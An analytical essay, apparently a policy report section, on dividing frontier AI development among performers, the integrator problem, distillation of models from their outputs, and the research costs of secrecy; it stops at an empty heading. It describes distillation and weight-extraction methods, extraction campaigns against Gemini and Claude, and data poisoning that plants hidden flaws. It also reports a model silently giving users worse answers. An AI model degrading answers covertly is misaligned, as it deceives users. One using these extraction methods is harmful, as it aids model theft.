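The sponsor of a frontier AI project has no finished design to divide among its performers, unlike a chip designer who uses split manufacturing to divide a completed design between two foundries. The performers supply data, code and techniques, and an integrator has to find out whether these work together, test the resulting model and fix whatever goes wrong. Los Alamos played this role for the atomic bomb. In an AI project, the integrator learns most of how the model was made and usually holds the model too. A sponsor that wants no performer to hold the complete capability must either trust the integrator as an exception or build a system that does the integration without letting anyone read its contents.

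### When people can design parts separately

An integrator can know fairly little about how the parts work if they have well-defined *interfaces*, the agreed points where one part uses another. A lamp maker needs to know the shape and voltage of a wall socket but nothing about the power station.

Good interfaces depend on where the boundaries between modules go. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes a line such as "the cat sat", makes every rotated version ("cat sat the", "sat the cat") and sorts the results alphabetically. In the usual approach, reading, rotating and sorting were separate modules, each written by a different programmer. All of the modules relied on the way the computer stored the lines, so a change in storage required changes to every module. In Parnas's version,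 one module stored the lines and supplied particular letters on request. The other programmers never learned how it worked, so a change in storage affected only that module.

Parnas concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to divide a system by its processing steps. He advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside a module. He wanted to make programs easier to change, but a sponsor trying to keep secrets needs the same kind of boundary. The obvious way to divide an AI project, into data, pretraining, post-training and evaluation, is the kind he warned against, because it follows the processing steps.

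Somebody also has to set the rules that all the modules share. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) calls these "design rules". Once everyone obeys them, designers can improve a hidden module without consulting anyone else. FlexOlmo's frozen public model was one such rule, since it let data owners train experts without talking to one another. Such rules take time to find. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) says that designers first have to learn which parts depend on which, and that if they divide the work too early, they miss hidden dependencies, which can make the whole system fail.

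The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organizations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. His article, reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, describes a company that put five people on one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three on another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, stresses Conway's less familiar point that a team's structure rules out some designs before anyone has considered them. If a data team and a training team can't talk to each other, they are unlikely to come up with a method that needs both.

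Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of whether people's working ties match the technical links between their tasks. Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70 percent found strong evidence that they do. But 56 percent of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, didn't support the idea. Strangers can evidently build closely connected software without sharing an office or an employer, but they can usually read all of one another's code, which a compartmentalized project would forbid.

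### How closely the steps of AI development depend on each other

Division works best when the interfaces between the parts are stable and known in advance. Some parts of AI development come close to this. An outside evaluator can send questions to a model and score the answers without knowing how the developer trained it, and a chip supplier can work from a specification.

The central research is harder to divide. Researchers use small training runs to choose the data mix, the architecture and the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose FrontierOrg's SUMMIT team chooses between two data mixes while its ALPINE team chooses between two learning rates. These are the scores that small test models would get:

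| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly web text | 60 | 55 |
| Mostly code | 58 | 64 |

The project starts with web text and the low rate, scoring 60. SUMMIT tries code, gets 58 and goes back to web text. ALPINE tries the high rate, gets 55 and goes back to the low rate. Neither team finds the score of 64, because that takes both changes at once.

An integrator could find the right combination by running all four. If each team supplied finished data or working code, the integrator wouldn't have to understand either team's methods, but it would still hold copies of both teams' work. Three settings with ten options each give 1,000 combinations, so the integrator would want to know enough to skip the hopeless ones.

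Post-training depends on the base model in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from a task it always fails or always solves. Suppose a team has written thousands of programming tasks for a base model that solves about a third of them. If the pretraining team then delivers a better base model that solves nearly all of them, most of those tasks are no longer useful. To warn its colleagues, the pretraining team would have had to tell them how the new model was turning out.

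Failures that could come from any team's work are harder still. Google's researchers described an example in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. About 20 times during training, the model's prediction error jumped. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump, skipped 200 to 500 batches of data and carried on. The error didn't jump again at the same point.

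The researchers concluded that the jumps came from particular batches reaching the model when its weights were in a particular state, not from bad data alone. When they trained an earlier copy of the model on the batches from around a jump, nothing unusual happened. They hadn't seen the problem in their smaller models, so small test runs wouldn't have revealed it.

If SUMMIT and ALPINE had belonged to different firms, SUMMIT could have inspected its data and ALPINE its code without either finding a fault. Whoever ran the test that cleared the data needed access to both the exact batches and a saved copy of the half-trained model.

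### Counting the links

Each pair of teams that needs to exchange information needs an approved channel. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* teams, so six teams could need up to 15 channels.

| Teams | Channels if every pair is linked | Channels if everything goes through an integrator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 |

Suppose every pair of teams exchanges one summary a week and two people have to approve each summary, as at RAND's ISL4. Six teams would need 30 approvals a week, and twelve would need 132. Sending everything through an integrator needs fewer channels, but the integrator has to read every summary and every team has to wait for the integrator.

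A sponsor could save work by linking only the teams that seem to need each other, but it might leave out a link that matters, or two teams might think they agree when they don't. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team used metric units and another used US customary ones. Edward Weiler, a senior NASA official, said the bigger problem was that the agency's checks failed to catch the error. Those checks were an integrator's job and required someone who could see both teams' numbers.

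### When the Pentagon hired an integrator

Even an integrator that buys most of its parts has to understand them. Colfer and Baldwin cite research on complex products made by many firms. It found that the companies coordinating the work "know more than they make". A sponsor without that knowledge may be tempted to hire a company that has it.

The US military hired large contractors, called *lead systems integrators*, to run complicated programs. These contractors did much of the work of setting a system's requirements and overall design, which officials had traditionally done themselves (Government Executive, *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program*, 2007). Supporters argued that such complex programs needed an integrator, and that it could improve technical oversight and innovation (Grasso, *Defense Acquisition*, Congressional Research Service, 2010).

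The Army chose Boeing in 2003 to help develop Future Combat Systems. The program consisted of 14 weapon systems and a network to connect them, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2007 testimony, GAO put the total cost at more than $200 billion. The Army said it lacked the staff and technical expertise to manage the program alone, according to Nextgov's *Army, FCS integrator relationship troubles GAO* (2007). GAO's auditors worried that this dependence on Boeing would make it harder for Army officials to oversee the company.

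The Coast Guard used a similar arrangement for Deepwater, a program to replace its aging ships and aircraft. Its integrator was a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which also built many of the parts. In Government Executive's *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (2007), David Walker, then the head of GAO, said the Coast Guard hadn't held the integrator accountable for making suppliers compete. Walker saw a different danger in the Army's close partnership with Boeing, where officials who helped make decisions could become invested in the outcomes.

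Both programs went badly. Deepwater lengthened eight patrol boats, but their hulls developed structural problems and the Coast Guard took them out of service in 2006. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009. Hiring an integrator was part of the trouble, but the Army had also gone ahead with technology that auditors thought was not ready.

Congress responded with a 2006 law that generally barred a lead systems integrator on a major defense system from having a direct financial interest in building that system's parts. Another law, signed in January 2008, barred the Pentagon from bringing in new lead systems integrators for major systems from October 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2009 law required new defense rules on integrators' conflicts of interest, and a 2010 bill that later became law barred the Coast Guard from using lead systems integrators, with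 some exceptions.

These limits left the government to do more of the work itself. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief from 1997 to 2001, had told Armed Forces Journal that he found it hard to picture the government as a systems integrator, because weapons had become more complex while the Pentagon had lost acquisition experts. The Coast Guard nevertheless began taking over that role on Deepwater in 2007. But it knew a good deal about ships, and few government agencies have comparable experience building frontier models.

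### Candidates for an AI integrator

| Integrator | What it would see | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | All the parts and the finished model | Auditors, Congress and an oversight board |
| One firm | The same, including its rivals' techniques | The sponsor, if it has enough experts |
| Consortium | The same, through staff from every member | The members, who would watch one another |
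| Automated build system | Everything inside the machine, but no person could read it | Experts who inspect its software and hardware |

A government laboratory wouldn't sell a rival model, so AI firms might trust it with their techniques. Its main handicap would be a lack of expertise. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that the government lacked a clear view of what frontier models could do, and quoted a former researcher who said AI firms were trying to stop staff from talking to officials. The laboratory could hire people from these firms, but they would arrive knowing their old employers' secrets and might later go back.

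The laboratory would also concentrate power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team for a government project, and a risk monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. These teams would also need access across the compartments, which would make the integrator easier to check but mean that more people know the whole recipe.

A leading AI firm would have the expertise to assemble the parts, but it would learn its competitors' methods and could use them in its own products. Applying the 2006 rule on financial interests would bar the firm from supplying any of the parts it assembled. That would deal with favoritism, but wouldn't stop the firm from using what it learned in its own models. A company that builds no frontier models would have less use for the secrets, but would probably be worse at assembling the parts.

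A consortium has the opposite problem. If five firms each send six engineers to a joint team, four rivals can watch any firm that tries to take the model for itself, but all five firms end up with employees who know the recipe. The sponsor could keep those engineers away from their old jobs for a few years, but it might have trouble finding any who would agree.

The automated build system is the only option that might keep the secret from everyone. Each performer would send encrypted data or code to a program running in an enclave, which would train the model and release only test scores. The performers could inspect the program beforehand and use attestation to confirm that the enclave was running it. Google's engineers handled jumps in PaLM's training loss with a simple routine that such a program could follow without human help.

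An unfamiliar failure would be harder to debug, because somebody would have to look inside the parts. An AI agent could do it, but the agent would see every compartment's work and would have to be kept from passing it on. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide to a research program that began in 2026, treats this as an unsolved problem. One of its challenges is to build enclosures that keep an agent from leaking or mixing secret data when it works across several classification levels.

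As with FlexOlmo's merged experts, nobody could inspect the performers' data for sabotage. The guide warns that even a few manipulated files in a training set can give a model hidden flaws that appear only in certain situations. People who can read a huge training set may also miss such files, but they have a chance of tracing a problem to its source.

The most workable of these arrangements seems to be a government laboratory that uses an automated system for routine work and lets a few people inspect it only when something breaks. This would keep the complete capability from private performers, though those few people could still betray it.

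### A program that doesn't need one

AI Forge shows how the government can avoid the integrator problem by choosing work that divides easily. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University-led teams propose short projects on 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas: explaining why AI systems behave as they do, keeping them under control and protecting them from attack. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026, and DARPA plans to update the list every six months. The program is meant to give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models.

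The projects don't have to fit together. A team can find a better way to explain a model's decisions even if another team fails to build a secure enclosure for agents. DARPA hopes for shared tools, standards and tests, but the guide describes no common model for the teams to build and names no integrator. DARPA wants frontier companies to invest in the most promising directions. Those companies already have complete models, so they would probably do most of the work of applying the results.

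One DARPA challenge could still help a project that does have to assemble its parts. DARPA wants a verifiable record of where every piece of an AI system came from, including code and data that other AI systems produced. The proposed methods include digital signatures and tests that compare one version of a model with the next. An integrator could use such a record to trace a faulty part to the firm that supplied it without inspecting the other firms' work. The record would help less with a failure like PaLM's, where the integrator would trace the problem to a batch of data that had caused no trouble in an earlier copy of the model.

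## Copying a model from its outputs

An integrator assembles a model so that people can use it, and anyone who uses it can save its outputs. *Distillation* means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs so that the student learns some of the teacher's abilities.

Suppose a firm wants its own model to prepare tax returns as well as FrontierOrg's does. It writes 10,000 tax questions, sends them to FrontierOrg's model (the "teacher") and saves the answers. Software can check many of the figures, so the firm discards answers with wrong figures and trains its own model (the "student") on the rest. The student predicts the teacher's answer to each question one token at a time, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, much as in pretraining. With enough good examples, the student improves even on tax questions the firm never sent to the teacher. The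 firm can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research center and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones and that academics often distill commercial models for research. The dispute is over competitors who distill a model against its owner's terms.

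### Why compartments don't help

FrontierOrg may have hidden the ALPINE team's recipe from the SUMMIT team for years, but its model's answers draw on both teams' work. A customer can train a model on those answers without knowing that either team exists.

The technical ways of dividing a model don't prevent this kind of copying either. Enclaves, split keys and multiparty computation hide the weights from whoever runs the model, but the user still receives its answers. If four firms each hold a quarter of the layers, none of them has the whole model, but any firm that may send it prompts can train a student model on the answers without colluding with anyone. An outside evaluator can do the same, as can a vendor who gets access to test new tasks.

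The student has its own architecture and its own weights, so a sponsor searching Firm A's servers for a stolen file wouldn't find one. But Firm A still doesn't know how the original model was trained, so although it can imitate this model, it has to collect more answers to keep up with the next one.

### What the outputs give away

A model's reasoning is often more useful for copying it than its answers alone. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. A student model trained on traces can imitate these steps, while one trained only on final answers has to find its own way to them. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. A student trained on full traces solved 80.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student trained on summaries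 of the traces solved 71.8 percent, or about 43 fewer problems. The report gives no score for the student before training, so it's unclear how much of the 71.8 percent came from Claude.

A model's probabilities also carry information. Before writing each token, the model calculates how likely every possible token is. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and everything else 3 percent. A user who sees only the text will usually get "Canberra". To estimate Sydney's probability, he would have to ask many times and count the answers. The typical error after *n* tries is √(0.07 × 0.93 / *n*), so he would need about 650 tries to bring that down to one percentage point. If the service displayed the probabilities, he would need only one try. Providers of leading models now withhold most of these probabilities.

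Older research used such numbers to recover a model's weights. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues did this with simple models that companies offered online. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying income by one secret number, multiplying debt by another and adding a third. An outsider can find all three numbers with three queries. An applicant with no income and no debt scores 1, so the third number is 1. Adding one unit of income raises the score to 3, so the first number is 2. An applicant with one unit of debt and no income scores −2, so the second number is −3.

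A language model has too many weights, combined in too complicated a way, for anyone to work them all out like this. But in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small, old OpenAI models for under $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's layers, which OpenAI had kept secret. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. A rival gains more from distillation anyway, because the student model only has to behave like the teacher.

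### How much ability passes

In one of the clearest experiments, from January 2025, DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to help produce about 800,000 examples and then trained smaller open models on them. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
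|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |

Larger students generally learned more, but the gains shrank as size increased, and every student stayed below the teacher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse at mathematics than a Qwen student less than half its size, perhaps because Qwen's makers had already trained it heavily on mathematics. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent when trained on the examples.

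A strong student model may need very few examples. In the s1 project, also from January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already solve 8 of the 30 AIME problems. It solved 11 when trained on 1,000 random examples, 15 when trained on 1,000 chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, and 16 when trained on all 59,000. One competition with 30 problems is a small test, but the results suggest that choosing examples well can matter more than having many. Training on the chosen thousand took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

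The student had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the examples mainly taught it to work through a problem at length. That helps a weak student less. Yuetai Li and colleagues found in 2025 that models with 3 billion weights or fewer often learned better from short explanations than from a strong teacher's long ones. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models to imitate ChatGPT, and human raters judged their answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and barely improved on tests of facts and skills that the examples hardly covered. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples.

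The performers in a divided project would be better prepared than anyone else to copy the model from its outputs. A criminal group that trains a small model on 10,000 answers gets an imitation, but a frontier lab already has a strong base model, data and chips, and may lack only the few skills that the new model has and its own doesn't.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI

The public argument began in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. Nolan (2025) reports in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI gave details. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied it directly, but Nolan notes that o1's step-by-step answers might have been enough for distillation.

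DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't included them on purpose. Other labs have since got good results with the training method DeepSeek published, which makes its account more believable, but nobody outside the company can check what was in the training set. In the months after the dispute, OpenAI tightened its information tenting, which could protect its research notes but couldn't stop customers from copying the answers it sold them.

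In a memo to a House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). The News reports that OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) does not identify who ran the campaign, but attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected Gemini's reasoning traces.

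### Anthropic's numbers

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese firms: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic says it linked each campaign to its lab with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases help from other firms. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

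The three firms had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which made it awkward for the company to complain about others training on its work.

By June the company had written to two senators about Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. In September it published much larger figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five:

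| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These counts measure what the labs collected, not what they gained. The labs used some exchanges to grade other models' work or clean up data, and Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed Claude's answers to their own customers. Even so, the counts are large compared with what the experiments needed. The 16 million exchanges from February are 20 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its students, and Alibaba's total is almost 190 times as many. Even DeepSeek's much smaller total of 150,000 is 150 times what the s1 project used.

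### Supplement or core?

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made stronger claims than any of the companies had. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

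The agencies' argument rests largely on the scale of the campaigns, which can't show how much the resulting models depended on them. Part of the chronology is also wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so some of the other models on the list could have helped with later versions, but not with the R1 that caused the original dispute.

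China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. That description of the technique is accurate, but it doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

Toner's view, from five months earlier, seems better supported. She sees strong evidence that Chinese firms distill American models and expects them to benefit. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, since they also have able researchers and other ways to acquire secrets. Distillation can speed up or replace some steps in training, mostly by supplying data, but unlike stolen weights, it can't reproduce a whole model. Just Security says Chinese models have trailed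 American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and cites a Brookings observation that distillation may partly explain how they get so close with much less computing power.

Since then Anthropic has reported from its own research that distilling a frontier model could help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the examples contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student gaining general reasoning ability, which helps with everything. If so, a sponsor can't protect a model's dangerous abilities just by refusing questions about them. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards.

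### Defenses and their price

Labs can make copying harder by showing users less. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide or summarize their models' full reasoning. In Anthropic's test, this lowered the score of the student model (the one trained on the outputs) by 8.6 percentage points. It also keeps honest users from checking how the model reached its answer.

Rate limits cap how much each account can collect. They work poorly alone, since the accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might need. A limit low enough to stop someone copying a model slowly would also frustrate the best customers.

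Anthropic detects distillation by looking for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. It also uses bans, identity checks and tighter control over access to reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the new measures cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same reduction, 10- to 100-fold, for reasoning tokens.

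That's a large improvement, but Anthropic can only count the copying it notices, and what remains could still be useful to copiers. If the reduction applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would be left. Copiers can also switch to other models. Zhipu gave up on copying the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

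The measures also burden honest customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that some developers had to update their software, and that the detection system may wrongly block up to one harmless request in a thousand. A company whose agents send 10,000 requests a day could lose as many as ten, and Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests. According to 许, Anthropic also said in its October announcement that it had turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, a meaningful loss of revenue. A lab with less money might choose not to look for copying.

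The American agencies also recommend that a lab subtly alter its answers when it suspects copying, so that the student learns less from them. Google says it has defenses that can degrade a student's performance. But an honest user might get a worse answer and never find out. Anthropic had this problem with a related safeguard in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 silently gave some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model, and that researchers objected. Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms because nobody can probe them, but called this "the wrong tradeoff". Fable 5 had switched openly from the start for requests that looked like distillation, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

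The US government has so far issued mostly advice and proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, condemned foreign distillation campaigns in a memo, according to ASIS International. Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to do so. A bipartisan bill from October would have the government's standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). As of October, distillation had not led the government to put any Chinese lab on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

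Labs would catch more copying if they shared more information, since a copier who spreads requests over several companies may look harmless to each one. They already share some, but Toner has heard that their lawyers advise limiting it for fear of antitrust claims. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to remove that worry. Toner also warns Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could hurt American companies' sales or take staff away from worse threats.

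### Who gets to use the model

The most reliable defense is to let fewer people use the model, because people without access can't collect its outputs. Every distillation campaign in Anthropic's September report targeted publicly available models. Anthropic observed no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it keeps from the general public, though it may have missed some.

Suppose a sponsor limits each of 50 cleared users to 100 prompts a day. They could collect 5,000 answers a day and would need 160 days to reach the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used. Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million on its busiest day. The sponsor would know who the 50 were, could record every prompt and could cancel a contract. But the group could collect a thousand well-chosen examples in a few hours, and if some of the 50 worked for a rival lab, they'd know which examples to choose. The sponsor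 might do better to give performers access only for particular tests, on the sponsor's own machines, where it can control what they take away.

A model with 50 users also earns little and helps few people. Hospitals, programmers, small companies and most of the people who defend computer networks would have to use older models. The sponsor could sell a weaker model or wait a year before selling the strong one, but rivals could start copying the strong model the day it went on sale. Until then, someone other than customers would have to pay for the chips.

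## What compartments cost in research speed

Research slows when researchers can't see one another's work. The best-known estimate of the delay is Szilard's claim that compartmentalization set the atomic bomb back by eighteen months, but it isn't reliable.

Compartments slow research partly because teams repeat each other's work. If FrontierOrg's ALPINE team spends two weeks discovering that a promising setting makes training unstable, the SUMMIT team can't read the result and may spend two weeks discovering the same thing.

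Researchers also wait for permission. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a researcher at the AI testing company Apollo Research, predicts that researchers will need approval to run experiments, use new tools and unlock a workspace that security software has shut by mistake. Officials tend to find secrecy easier to impose than to lift. During the Second World War, four American agencies reviewed patent applications. Any one of them could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to release it, which took two to six months.

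When compartments keep researchers from combining their ideas, the loss is harder to measure, because nobody asks for a result they don't know exists. Abelson's columns for enriching uranium could have helped Oak Ridge for months before Groves knew how far the work had come.

Some people also refuse to work under compartment rules. Condon left Los Alamos after a month, during the war. An AI researcher with an offer from a less restrictive lab can leave more easily.

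### Secret patents

The wartime patents provide the best measurement of how prolonged secrecy affects later research. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and it issued more than 11,000 such orders. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945, so an inventor might have kept quiet for anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when they applied.

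*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) measured the gap between secret and open patents of the same type and year, and checked whether it changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. Simply comparing all secret patents with open ones would have made secrecy look good for research, because officials had picked out important inventions for secrecy.

Secret patent applications from 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer than others to be granted. Among firms that weren't contractors for the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent. Most of the difference came from citing inventions filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that inventors didn't permanently forget the original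 ideas.

Firms with many secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. They may have kept inventing without applying for patents. But small firms reacted most strongly, which Gross takes as a sign that they cut back on research.

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for the research office's own contractors. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and they had a government customer. An AI sponsor's performers would be in much the same position, so this half of the study is the more encouraging one. It provides little evidence about daily delays, though, since a citation shows only that related work eventually appeared. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after 1945 and would have been the closest match to a secret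 AI project.

The orders did keep inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945.

### Genes and living libraries

Research can slow down even when everyone can see the information. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project hadn't yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but companies had to negotiate a license for any product based on it. The public project had sequenced the same genes by 2003, which ended Celera's control.

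Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3 percent were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had targeted medically promising genes first. After allowing for this, Williams estimated that Celera's terms had reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

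Williams's most useful test for a sponsor covered only Celera's genes. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict which group it was in. Once freed, the second group had as many new publications per year as the first, but knowledge of what its genes did remained behind. The data were consistent with one extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year.

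Celera restricted its data by contract but didn't hide it, so secrecy could slow research more. But a biologist put off by Celera's terms could study a different gene, so research across biology may have fallen by less than 20 to 30 percent. Dr. Chen has no similar alternative if she needs to know how ALPINE's recipe responds to her data.

*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, 2011) examines the reverse case, in which an institution makes sharing easier. Biological resource centers check cell cultures and other living materials, store them and supply them to scientists. Some collections moved into these centers for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. The paper compares citations to the research behind those materials, before and after the move, with citations to similar research, and finds that the centers increased the influence of the original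 discoveries.

The discoveries were already in print, so the gain came from access to materials that other scientists could trust. Stern told MIT News that producing knowledge doesn't necessarily mean others can use it. An AI team may need tested code or a saved copy of a half-trained model when a compartment's rules allow only a written summary. The size of the effect probably differs for AI, because software is much easier to copy and check than a cell culture.

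### A three-day wait

These studies cover years, while a compartment would delay research by days at a time, but these short delays can add up. With invented numbers, suppose each FrontierOrg experiment takes 5 days, and 30 percent of them also need an answer from another compartment, which takes 3 days to arrive. The average wait is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 days, so the average experiment takes 5.9 days and the team's output falls by about 15 percent.

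Now suppose AI agents cut the experiment to 1 day, but the people who approve and write the answers work at the same pace as before. The average becomes 1.9 days, and the team produces 47 percent less than it would without compartments.

| Length of experiment | Average with the wait | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5.9 days | 15% |
| 1 day | 1.9 days | 47% |
| 0.1 days | 1.0 day | 90% |

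In general, if an experiment takes *E* days and a share *q* of experiments wait *D* days for an answer, the share of output lost is *qD*/(*E* + *qD*). For the same wait, this share grows as *E* shrinks. In this example, agents make the open lab five times as fast but the divided lab only about three times as fast. To bring the loss back to 15 percent with one-day experiments, answers would have to arrive in about 14 hours.

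The calculation assumes that the team does nothing while it waits. A team with other experiments to run would lose less, at least until it ran out of chips. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, a series of 20 experiments takes 38 days on average instead of 20.

The three-day wait may also be an underestimate. A team with one-day experiments sends a question about every 6 days, compared with every 20 days before, so the approvers get about three times as many requests. Unless they speed up too, a queue forms. AI could help by drafting the answers and checking them for secrets, but the approvers would then be trusting it with secrets from both compartments.

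### Agents under need-to-know

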